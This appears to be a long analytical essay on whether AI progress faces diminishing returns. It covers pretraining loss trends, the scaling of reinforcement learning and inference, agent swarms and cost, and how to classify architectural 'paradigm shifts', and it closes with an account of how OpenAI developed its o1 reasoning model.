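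A bigger problem is that the set contains only code. A lab can lower its loss on code by adding more code to the training data, without making the model better at predicting anything else. Raschka lists the share of code in the training data among the dull details that may produce future gains. Pachocki concedes that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor measure of their general ability, given what OpenAI trained them on. OpenAI cares much more about coding than it did in 2022, so some of the improvement may come from a change in its models' training data. Earlier models may also have written some of the code in the set, which might make it unusually easy for later models from the same company to predict. Scores on ordinary prose for the same 13 models would show how much these effects matter.

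OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi passes on a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to cut the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If it needed 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 per token, compared with GPT-4's 0.91. Without a correction, the flat stretch after GPT-4 would partly reflect the new tokenizer rather than a lack of progress. The change came about two years too early to explain the 2026 break. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes would remove the problem, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, has suggested that labs report their results that way.

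Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement applies to the whole chart. thezvi thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely. The level stretch seems more likely to be an artefact than the later fall, because a modest bias of either kind described above could make a slow decline look flat, or the reverse, while only a large bias could create a fall of 0.15.

With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft also ran its own MAI-2 Base on the same held-out set, with the same tokenizer, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819. This is about the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes it less likely that the low scores come from some peculiarity of OpenAI's training. But Microsoft's result can't confirm the scores of the older OpenAI models, and the shape of the curve depends on those.

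Anthropic's data is a more independent check. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, and it also falls over time. (Jared Kaplan led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.) He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on development. Anthropic's values aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because labs use different test sets and tokenizers, but two competing companies have now reported falling loss.

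According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers raised a different objection: a low perplexity score doesn't prove that a model is accurate. This is true, and it limits what we can learn from loss about a finished product. It matters less here because pretraining scaling laws describe how loss changes with scale.

### Why the series can't show returns to compute

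OpenAI's chart has the date on its horizontal axis, so it cannot show returns per unit of compute. As with METR's chart of time horizons, a large enough increase in compute could hide poor returns. Raschka takes OpenAI's chart as confirmation that pretraining is not plateauing, but still asks for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis.

To see how much this matters, we can roughly estimate how much additional effective compute a scaling law would require for the fall from 0.91 to 0.76. The estimate depends on the floor E and the exponent α, and outsiders know neither for OpenAI's code. The exponents below are Kaplan's 0.05 from 2020 and the 0.16 implied by Hoffmann's fit, both measured on other text.

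| Assumed floor | Assumed exponent | Effective compute required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.05 | 37× |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | about 9,000× |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 17× |

The published losses are the same under all three sets of assumptions, but the law's predictions differ. If OpenAI had increased effective compute a thousandfold, then under the second set its models would have done better than the law predicted, while under the other two they would have done much worse and returns would have flattened sharply.

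The level stretch is just as ambiguous. If OpenAI used about as much effective compute to pretrain GPT-5.2 as it had used for GPT-4, the scaling law predicts about the same loss, and the level stretch is no sign that returns flattened. If OpenAI used fifty times as much, the level stretch would be strong evidence that they did. Epoch's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 supports the first possibility, as does gw's story. On the available evidence, a slowdown in inputs explains 2023 to 2025 better than a flattening of returns, but that judgement depends on outside estimates of compute.

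OpenAI would probably have to publish the number of operations, the model size and the amount of training data for each point. Ideally, it would also publish a few small runs of the same recipe, which labs make anyway when they plan large ones. Outsiders could use the small runs to estimate the slope of the scaling law and check whether the large model fell on the line the law predicts.

### Better data or better models

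Even a chart with compute on the horizontal axis would not show the sources of progress separately. Effective compute grows when a lab buys chips, finds better data or finds a better design, and these sources could run out at different times. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate data from design with an experiment small enough to run outside an AI lab.

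For each year from 2019 to 2025, the study used an open model recipe that captured that year's publicly known methods and a public training dataset from the same year. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differ in features such as the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and how the model represents word order. The datasets start with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 they include Ultra-FineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to pick out, from scrapes of the whole internet, the text most likely to improve a model.

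Patel and Han then trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data, or the reverse. They couldn't compare the models by loss, because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its training data. Instead they used OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Benchmark scores are noisier than loss, so they repeated runs with different random starting points.

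At a budget of 10^19 operations, newer data brought a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency, meaning that a model trained on it needs a twelfth of the compute to reach the same score. Newer model recipes brought a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains hardly depended on each other, since a linear model that adds their effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplying them therefore gives a total gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is lower than the threefold yearly gain from algorithms that Genewein and colleagues use for the frontier, though the two figures come from very different scales and methods.

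The experiment's small scale is the main reason for caution. Transformer's comparison with GPT-2 implies that OpenAI used around 10^21 operations to train that model in 2019, so the largest runs in this experiment used about a hundredth of GPT-2's compute. A run of 10^27 operations would be 100 million times larger than those runs. Patel and Han themselves give reasons to expect a different balance at the frontier. A small model has little capacity to waste, so it benefits greatly from carefully selected training text. Mediocre text does less harm to a large model, and strict filtering would leave so little text that the model would have to train on it dozens of times, which gives worse results than using a larger, less selective dataset. Labs also train frontier models on far more data than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, up to a hundred times more, because smaller models are cheaper to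 run.

The 12-fold gain may come only from better text and not from more of it, whereas frontier labs need both. If the largest runs followed the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, each model had about 290 million parameters and was trained on about 6 billion tokens, fewer than even the smallest dataset, OpenWebText, contains.

Research on model design could still have been important despite a gain of only 3.7-fold. Patel and Han argue that its main contribution was to make large amounts of compute usable at all. As models and clusters grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs short and chips are idle while data reaches them. Researchers removed these obstacles with steadier training methods, faster software for attention, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. Most of these obstacles don't arise in an experiment at 10^19 operations,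 so it can't measure the benefit of removing them. This fits gw's account of OpenAI's trouble, in which the obstacle was getting a large run to work.

The experiment is mixed evidence for the first premise of the optimistic answer. Much of the apparent return to scale may have come from better data, and it's unclear how long labs can keep improving a mostly fixed stock of human text. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data, which is text that models generate for training. They say that the main driver of pretraining progress would stall if synthetic data added little, but that they have no active reason to expect this. More hopefully, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has observed that many past improvements in data are the sort that automated researchers could find by trial and error, training a model on each variant and comparing the scores.

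### The AI100 panel's claim of limits

The most prominent recent statement on the other side is *AI Goes Mainstream*, published on 10 November 2026. It is the third report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the 12-person panel, which includes Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but thinks the approach is reaching its limits because new high-quality data is running short and the compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

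Both reasons concern a slowdown in inputs, and neither is a measurement of a model whose loss was higher than predicted. The panel's verdict is therefore compatible with the falling losses at OpenAI and Anthropic, even though one headline on Constantin's article describes scaling as "running out of road".

The point about data is more serious if Patel and Han's result carries over to large models, since a shortage would then limit the largest source of efficiency gains so far. The point about cost depends on how long investors will fund bigger runs before seeing returns. The panel finds that investment in data centres and chips has surpassed earlier booms, but that the economic benefits of AI don't yet appear in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. Investors have been willing to wait so far, but they could lose patience even if each run still reached the loss that the scaling law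 predicted.

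## Returns to reinforcement learning and to longer reasoning

OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came mostly from reinforcement learning (RL) and from letting models reason for longer before they answer. Labs started with very little of either, so the first large increases cost little. Later increases by the same factor cost much more, and researchers disagree about how much they still improve the models.

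### How checkable tasks teach a model

RL on checkable tasks needs a large set of problems whose answers a program can verify. The model attempts each problem several times, and the program typically scores a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0. The training algorithm then compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

advantage = score of the attempt − average score of the group

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. The algorithm makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Nobody has to write a worked solution, so RL can lead a model to methods that aren't in its training data.

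But each attempt teaches the model very little. During pretraining, the model gets a correction on every token it predicts, whereas during RL it may write 12,000 tokens of reasoning and get a single score. That score carries at most one bit of information and doesn't identify the step that went wrong. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of training compute as next-token prediction.

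When every attempt at a problem gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. In a group of 16 attempts, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail every attempt 85% of the time, and one that solves it 99% of the time will pass every attempt equally often. A lab therefore needs a steady supply of problems that its model solves sometimes but not always. A better base model helps because it occasionally solves problems that a weaker one never would.

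Longer reasoning improves a model's answers without changing its weights. When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, it published a chart of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. Ord finds a similar rate of improvement for Anthropic's first reasoning model and for several OpenAI models on another reasoning test, though scores level off sooner for some combinations of model and test.

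### A ceiling for each recipe

Pretraining had scaling laws from 2020, but outsiders had little comparable for RL until Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, reported experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. (A GPU-hour is one graphics chip working for an hour.) They trained mostly a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding back 1,000 for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each held-back problem 16 times, and the researchers recorded the share of correct answers. The results fitted a sigmoid:

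R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C units of RL compute, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its eventual gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. If B is 2, the run reaches 80% of that gain at twice C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with their best recipe, ScaleRL, then continued the run to 100,000. The later results fell close to the predicted curve. The researchers also changed the recipe one part at a time and compared the fitted curves.

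| Change to the recipe | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A different formula for turning scores into weight changes | Raised the ceiling by a large margin |
| Larger batches of problems | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| Room for longer reasoning during training | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| A larger model | Much higher ceiling; beat the small model with a sixth of its RL compute |
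| Less idle time for the chips | Similar ceiling, reached sooner |
| Other ways of normalising the advantages | Little difference |

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, describes model size as the most effective of these ways to scale. A lab that improves its pretraining can therefore also raise the limit on what its RL can achieve.

A change that raises the ceiling of a poor recipe may only help a good one reach its ceiling faster. When Khatri and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from the finished recipe, most versions still reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Even the arithmetic fix made little difference to the small model in that test, although it helped a larger one.

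The formula applies to one model, one set of problems and one recipe. A run that levels off shows that this combination is nearly exhausted, but it is weak evidence of what the next recipe will achieve. More precise arithmetic, a minor engineering change, raised the ceiling by nine points. Some levelling off is inevitable because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, and a lab can respond by moving to harder problems. None of this guarantees a better recipe. Khatri and colleagues built ScaleRL from existing methods, and they don't consider it final.

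It's also unclear how well the data determine a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both the sigmoid and a law with no ceiling, under which each doubling of compute adds the same gain. Both matched the data in the fitted range almost perfectly. The plateau usually appears only at more compute than most researchers can afford. Extrapolation was highly reliable up to about twice the fitted compute in mathematics, and less so in coding and planning. Khatri's longest run also tested extrapolation over only a doubling of compute. Predicting the learning curve over that range can help a lab choose a recipe for its next run, and Interconnects' *How to scale RL* describes this as the labs' own approach. But such predictions are much weaker evidence about where returns to RL will flatten.

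### Ord's argument

Ord's case for diminishing returns, written in November 2025, starts from the other half of OpenAI's o1 chart, which plots the AIME score against RL compute. The line is half as steep as the one for inference. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the compute. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and o3 shows roughly the same rate, with the score rising from 26% to 88% as compute increased 10,000 times.

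Ord then compares RL with pretraining, taking the hundredfold rise in compute between GPT generations as his unit. Two earlier studies estimated that matching a hundredfold rise in training takes about a thousandfold rise in inference. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, the equivalences are these:

| Pretraining | Inference | RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| | 3× | 10× |
| | 100× | 10,000× |
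| 100× (one GPT generation) | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

Scaling RL nevertheless added little to the total cost of training at first, because RL used so little compute relative to pretraining. If RL compute equals 1% of pretraining compute, multiplying it by ten raises total compute from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining amount. Once the two are equal, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times that amount. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached equal RL and pretraining compute in July 2025. Ord estimated that labs had already multiplied RL compute by about a million while at most doubling the total cost of training. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning before further scaling became too expensive.

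His other concern is that RL helps largely by making longer answers useful. When he compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the version it was probably derived from, he found a modest improvement at equal length and a much larger one from chains of thought about 30 times as long. A lab pays for training once and can spread that cost over all its users, but the extra tokens add to the cost of every answer.

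Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that, for tasks a model can already solve with enough inference, adding inference often costs less than adding RL. But RL also lets models do tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference. Epoch considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin, since Ord read slopes from a few points on charts whose compute values OpenAI had mostly removed. It also points out that ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, a common earlier method, and that OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL compute while it was a small part of the total cost.

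The steepness of such curves varies even more than Epoch's comparison suggests. If scores follow a sigmoid from 0 to 100%, Ord's 10,000-fold rule corresponds to a B of about 0.3, while Khatri and colleagues measured about 2 for ScaleRL. Their small model, which made repeated passes over one set of mathematics problems, isn't comparable to o3, and a steeper curve also levels off sooner. Still, the gap is wide enough that it's unsafe to assume one company's early slope holds for RL in general.

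Ord's million-fold figure is less well supported than his 10,000-fold one because it multiplies several rough estimates, including one from a study of board games. His comparison of o3 with GPT-5 adds little, since he has to assume how much RL compute GPT-5 used. His gloomiest conclusion, that labs may be losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence, assumes that pretraining has stalled, but OpenAI's base models have improved sharply since he wrote. His accounting is harder to dispute. Once RL is the largest part of the training bill, each further tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total bill almost tenfold, however steeply performance rises with RL compute.

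### Many agents at once

A lab can also use inference compute to run many copies of a model in parallel. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that around 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in 88 hours. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that some researchers now see such swarms as a new kind of scaling.

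The futurist Ramez Naam argued against high expectations in October 2026. He thinks extra agents are useful for solving many problems quickly, but that the gains soon become tiny when the problems are harder. If output grows as the number of agents raised to the power 0.5, doubling output takes 4 times as many agents. With an exponent of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and with 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. Under logarithmic growth, each doubling of agents adds only a fixed amount of output, and still weaker patterns may reach a plateau. Naam classes the clearest evidence from larger teams as logarithmic or weaker. By contrast, one model of AI-driven research that he criticises assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast.

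One of Naam's figures comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold, so experiments grew roughly as token use to the power of 0.1. But the number of experiments is a crude measure of useful work, and a shortage of chips could limit that number however good the agents were. Naam says he has less experimental data than he would like and that the returns may change.

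Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 fit his distinction between speed and difficulty. According to Understanding AI, performance improved most when the number of agents rose from 1 to 10. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, gave the swarm less than 10% of the credit for the Navier–Stokes result and the underlying model most of the rest. He didn't know whether 1,000 agents would have done nearly as well, because OpenAI hadn't paid to run the comparison.

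Other evidence is less favourable to Naam. Researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley found that teams of agents beat single agents on certain benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only a team finished. The sample of tasks was small, but the teams' advantage on them was not just speed.

Ord quantifies the speed gain using a common assumption in economics, that research speeds up in proportion to N^λ, where N is the number of workers and λ measures how well the work divides among them. Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, similar to the values for human teams. At those values, 10,000 agents would work about 100 to 630 times as fast as one. Each result would take about 16 to 100 times as much total labour, which a lab in a hurry might find worthwhile.

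Adding agents can lower performance by making coordination harder, but this formula can't capture that because N^λ never falls as agents are added. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* reports a study by NTT Research and Harvard in which performance improved up to a point and then declined. In one test, each agent saw only part of a national flag, and the group had to agree on which flag it was. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* gives 16 as the best number of agents. Smaller groups lacked evidence, and larger ones split into camps. This test is a poor model of AI research, where agents can often settle a disagreement by running an experiment.

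### Whether progress has slowed

Progress need not slow when each input has diminishing returns, because labs can increase the inputs, combine them or find better methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, compared with less than 10 minutes a year earlier. A threefold rise in a year means a doubling time of under eight months. METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were recently advancing about twice as fast as before is also evidence against a slowdown. Even Naam, who doubts that AI research will accelerate itself explosively, expects "incredibly rapid AI progress" by the standards of other technologies.

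METR's time horizons are limited as evidence of how fast models are improving. The scale has no upper bound, but estimating a horizon requires tasks that people have timed and that the model sometimes fails. When the best models finish nearly every task in the test suite, their results establish only a minimum horizon. The chart is then least informative about the newest models, and if the curve flattens there, it may mean only that METR has run out of hard tasks.

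The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces this problem by putting results from many benchmarks on a common scale, but like METR's chart, it can't show returns to compute. Its slopes before and after April 2024 are also hard to compare, because reasoning models arrived in the later period, when labs could increase RL compute a millionfold for little money. If Ord's accounting is right, part of any acceleration in those years came from this cheap increase, which labs can't repeat.

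### Cheaper answers and dearer frontiers

The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability has fallen fast. Epoch gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same result. Because GPT-5.2 was more expensive per token, the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch very roughly estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, because of smaller models, shorter reasoning, better software and cheaper chips. More recently, OpenAI pitched GPT-6.1 Sol as approaching the quality of its flagship Astra at a much lower price, according to Zvi's *AI #188*.

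Epoch warns that benchmarks may exaggerate this trend. Developers often make cheap models by training them to imitate the answers of expensive ones. Models trained this way do especially well on benchmarks but tend to be more brittle in other uses. A model below some size may also be unable to be a competent general agent, however well its developer trains it.

At the frontier, however, costs are rising. Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) argues that the cost of each use now has to grow exponentially to keep capability on trend. Suppose an answer costs $1 at 20% accuracy. At Ord's rate for inference, 50% accuracy would cost $10 and 80% would cost $100. The first 30-point gain would add $9 to the cost, and the second would add $90. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord described an extreme case in which a preview version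 of o3 wrote about as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* while working on a puzzle that a person would solve for less than $5.

Falling prices eventually make any particular answer affordable. At Epoch's rate, a job that costs 100 times too much today would become affordable in two to three years. But waiting doesn't help a customer who always wants the best available answer, or a lab that uses its own strongest models for research. Ord says frontier developers already spend more on running their models than on training them. If answers keep getting longer, running the current models will take up chips that labs could otherwise use to train the next ones or to test a different method.

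## What counts as a new paradigm, and whether a lab has jumped before

OpenAI's shift to reasoning models is the best recent example of a lab changing how it improves its systems. Optimists can cite it as evidence that labs adopt a new method before the old one fails. But a reasoning model is still a pretrained transformer, so it's debatable how new the method was. People use "new paradigm" for everything from an extra stage of training to chips that imitate nerve cells. A lab that can easily add a training stage may find it very hard to change its architecture or its chips.

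### Where to draw the line

Genewein and colleagues describe the current paradigm as pretraining a large transformer on human-generated data, fine-tuning it in several stages and then freezing its weights. They call a change an evolution of this paradigm if a very large research community is already working on it with frontier-scale models. Their examples include continual learning, near-unlimited context, and training agents to make good decisions in interactive environments, and they expect human-level AI to need some of these. They use "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as completely new architectures or optimisation procedures. The possibilities they mention include spiking neurons (artificial neurons that communicate in brief pulses, as brain cells do), analog computing, and pretraining based on RL.

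This makes the difference partly a matter of popularity, since an obscure idea would go from shift to evolution if enough researchers took it up. It also makes their claim that shifts are nearly impossible to forecast partly true by definition, because the ideas that are easiest to forecast are the ones many people are pursuing, and those already count as evolutions. Some of their examples are also hard to place. They class continual learning as an evolution, even though they describe the current paradigm as having frozen weights. They do the same with Mamba, an architecture that processes text without attention, although by their definition a completely new architecture is a shift. World models, which a system could use to simulate the consequences of its actions, appear under both headings.

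It is more useful to classify a change by what it replaces. An evolution, as defined here, keeps the pretrained transformer and adds to it or modifies it. A paradigm shift replaces the architecture or the way of learning that the current recipe depends on. By this definition, replacing all of a model's attention layers with Mamba would be a paradigm shift, however many people had worked on it.

Evolutions can add up to large gains. Genewein and colleagues attribute the past decade's gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. A field could therefore progress quickly for a long time without a paradigm shift.

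Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, treats novelty as a matter of degree. He asks "how much of a new paradigm do we need?" and answers with a kind of family tree. Its landmarks are neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and chain of thought in 2024. Today's chatbots share a very recent ancestor with one another and only a distant one with everything else that descends from the networks of 1967. The further back a future system branches off, the more novel it is. LeCun thinks the first human-level systems may use deep learning but not language models, which puts his branch somewhere between 2010 and 2017. Alexander himself thinks that such systems will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one. (He also uses the dates on the tree to estimate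 when the next landmark might come.)

The tree describes paradigms better than a yes-or-no definition does, but it can't show branches merging. Reasoning models combine language models with RL. SemiAnalysis points out that RL is the older technique and was used in the systems that mastered Go and chess. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the next paradigm would probably involve "integration of all the different ideas that came in the past". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, also expects deep learning to be combined with something else. Such a system might work very differently from today's without containing any new idea.

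Distance on the tree is also a poor guide to how hard a move would be. A model without attention would branch off before 2017, but a lab could train it on the same text, give it the same RL tasks and perhaps run it on the same chips. Spiking neurons might require new chips. Whether a lab can avoid a pause depends more on how much of its hardware, data and trained models it can keep than on how far back the new design branches off.

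### Hard cases

Mixture-of-experts is the clearest case of a change within the existing paradigm. It replaces the single small network in a transformer layer with many, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. It doesn't change attention or next-token prediction. Genewein and colleagues discuss it as a way of scaling, because it lets a lab build models with a trillion parameters while keeping energy and compute use manageable. The rules of Manifold's prediction market *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* exclude mixture-of-experts from the list of new architectures but include diffusion-based language models.

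Training on human feedback, in which people's preferences supply the scores for RL, is harder to judge because it had such large effects. Alexander counts it among the landmarks, but it kept the same base model, so it was an evolution. Genewein and colleagues now include RL-based fine-tuning in their description of the current paradigm, though someone describing the paradigm in 2020 might well have left it out. If continual learning succeeds, a description written in 2030 may include that too, and its author could then claim that AI had never needed a new paradigm. Forecasts that "the current paradigm" will be enough are hard to refute when its definition can keep expanding to include whatever works.

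Reasoning models also keep the base. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI made o1 by applying RL to its existing GPT-4o. Łukasz Kaiser, who co-invented the transformer at Google and later worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, calls them "the same models", usually transformers. Yet Kaiser's *Learning Powerful Models* (2025) presents them as the third step in a series, after recurrent networks and transformers, based on how much memory and computation each can use. A recurrent network's memory is fixed, a transformer's grows with the text, and a reasoning model can lengthen the text itself. If it adds 9,000 tokens of reasoning to a 1,000-token question, it has ten times as much text to draw on and makes about a hundred times as many comparisons between tokens.

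The step from transformers to reasoning models is comparable, by Kaiser's measure, to the step from recurrent networks to transformers. But reasoning models are only an evolution under the definition used here, because labs added RL on top of pretraining. Both descriptions are correct, since a change can greatly increase what a system can do while replacing very little of it.

The hardest case to classify is a hybrid, which uses attention in some layers and a mechanism that needs less compute in the others. Suppose one layer in eight uses attention and the rest use Mamba. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts a model as a transformer if attention layers do most of the passing of information between tokens. Judged simply by the number of layers, this hybrid would not be a transformer. The other Manifold market accepts "a significant fusion of a transformer with other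 components" as a new architecture. Genewein and colleagues would presumably call the hybrid an evolution, since they call even Mamba an evolution.

The line is blurred further because attention and recurrence can be the same thing. The Manifold rule about transformers also accepts linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. For token t, a simple version computes

oₜ = Σ (qₜ · kᵢ) vᵢ, summed over all tokens i up to t

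where q, k and v are the queries, keys and values. Because nothing has to be normalised across tokens, the sum can be rearranged as

oₜ = Sₜqₜ, with Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

The first form compares the token with every earlier one, as a transformer does. The second carries a running summary S from each token to the next, as a recurrent network does, and gives the same output. If keys and values are 128 numbers long, S holds 16,384 numbers no matter how long the text is, while ordinary attention would have to store 25.6 million for a text of 100,000 tokens. A model built entirely from layers that can be computed in both forms would count as a transformer under Manifold's rule, even though it could run as a recurrent network.

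| Change | What it replaces | New pretraining run needed? | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture-of-experts | The small network in each layer | Usually | Evolution |
| Training on human feedback | Nothing; adds a stage | No | Evolution |
| Reasoning models | Nothing; adds a stage and longer answers | No | Evolution |
| Hybrid with some attention | Most attention layers | Usually | Borderline |
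| Mamba in every layer | All attention layers | Usually | Shift |
| Spiking neurons on new chips | Architecture and hardware | Yes | Shift |

The pretraining column matters most for a possible pause. A lab that adds a stage can start from its best existing model, but a lab that changes the architecture usually has to build a new base model before it knows how good the final system will be.

### A bet on the transformer

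Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, and the researcher Jonathan Frankle have a bet on whether the transformer will keep its lead. According to *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money Manifold market on the bet, the proposition is that a "Transformer-like" model will still have the best results on the majority of language-processing benchmarks when 2027 begins. The bet is older than ChatGPT, since the show notes of the CS224U podcast's *Podcast episode* with Rush, from October 2022, already list it.

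Forecasters have given quite different odds. On Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*, 16 forecasters put the probability at 90% in February 2025. Manifold traders put the odds at only 56% that August and 64% in April 2026. Some of the difference may come from the wording, since one Manifold trader asked whether hybrids would count. Another trader stopped betting against the transformer after concluding that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on better RL.

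The proposition looks very likely to hold, with the date now weeks away. Tworek, who worked on o1 at OpenAI, said in January 2026 that all the major labs were optimising the same transformer technology, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. A lab could have changed its architecture since then without announcing it, but it would most likely have moved to a hybrid, and many hybrids would still count as "Transformer-like".

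The bet gives the question a date and a criterion, which most arguments about paradigms lack. But it tests only which kind of model leads. The result wouldn't change if a successor worked better at small scale but no lab had yet scaled it up, or if returns to scaling flattened equally for every lab.

### How the transformer replaced recurrent networks

The transformer's rise is the clearest example of replacement in language modelling. Kaiser recalls that after Sutskever published work on sequence-to-sequence learning with deep recurrent networks in 2014, people wondered whether such networks might be the last model anyone would need. Within three years, Kaiser and his colleagues at Google had published the transformer. He says they wanted a model with more computational power that was still easy to train. The transformer also beat recurrent networks by a wide margin at parsing sentences,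 a task with little training data.

Google invented the transformer, but OpenAI made the most of it by scaling up the GPT series over several years. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew recalls that after OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, its leading researchers thought the next steps were fairly obvious. Tworek says the wider industry committed to transformers at about the same time.

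Kaiser says researchers replaced recurrent networks because they saw how to do better, and he doesn't suggest that results had stopped improving. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes labs can replace the transformer early, because the shift apparently came before recurrent networks had reached their ceiling. Genewein and colleagues expect shifts to come mainly after an old method has reached its ceiling.

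But replacing a method was much easier in 2017. Google's record-setting transformer took 28 chip-days to train, whereas a three-month run on 100,000 chips takes about nine million chip-days. Researchers can still test a new design at small scale, but a small test no longer shows that the design beats the best existing system. Labs in 2017 also didn't have products with hundreds of millions of users that depended on the old architecture.

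### OpenAI's long route to o1

Jerry Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019 and became its vice-president of research before leaving to start his own company. He gave his fullest account of how o1 came about in an interview on the show MTS. The journalist 许 wrote up the interview in Chinese in *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*. McGrew and Kaiser, who were also at OpenAI, have described parts of the same history.

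Tworek says that at a company-wide meeting in early 2019, Sutskever set out OpenAI's plan to train a huge generative model on all the data it could get and then train the model with RL. When OpenAI began training GPT-3, Tworek's first thought was how to apply RL to it. Experiments combining the two led to the original Codex, a model for writing code. McGrew remembers early experiments with test-time compute in 2020 and says OpenAI began to develop reasoning in earnest in 2021, after several researchers had left to found Anthropic.

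One reason for the effort was a discouraging projection. Some time between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, Kaiser says, researchers at OpenAI looked at how well models of increasing size solved GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The best got about 35% right. The trend implied that a model would need hundreds of trillions of parameters to reach 60%, and the internet didn't hold enough text to train it. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 200 trillion parameters would need 4,000 trillion tokens. The filtered text collections that Genewein and colleagues cite reach about three trillion tokens.

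Bigger models were still improving at these problems, so returns had not flattened in the strict sense. But Kaiser complained that reaching 90% this way would be extremely expensive. OpenAI was looking for another method because of the expected cost of scaling, years before anyone could claim that pretraining had stalled.

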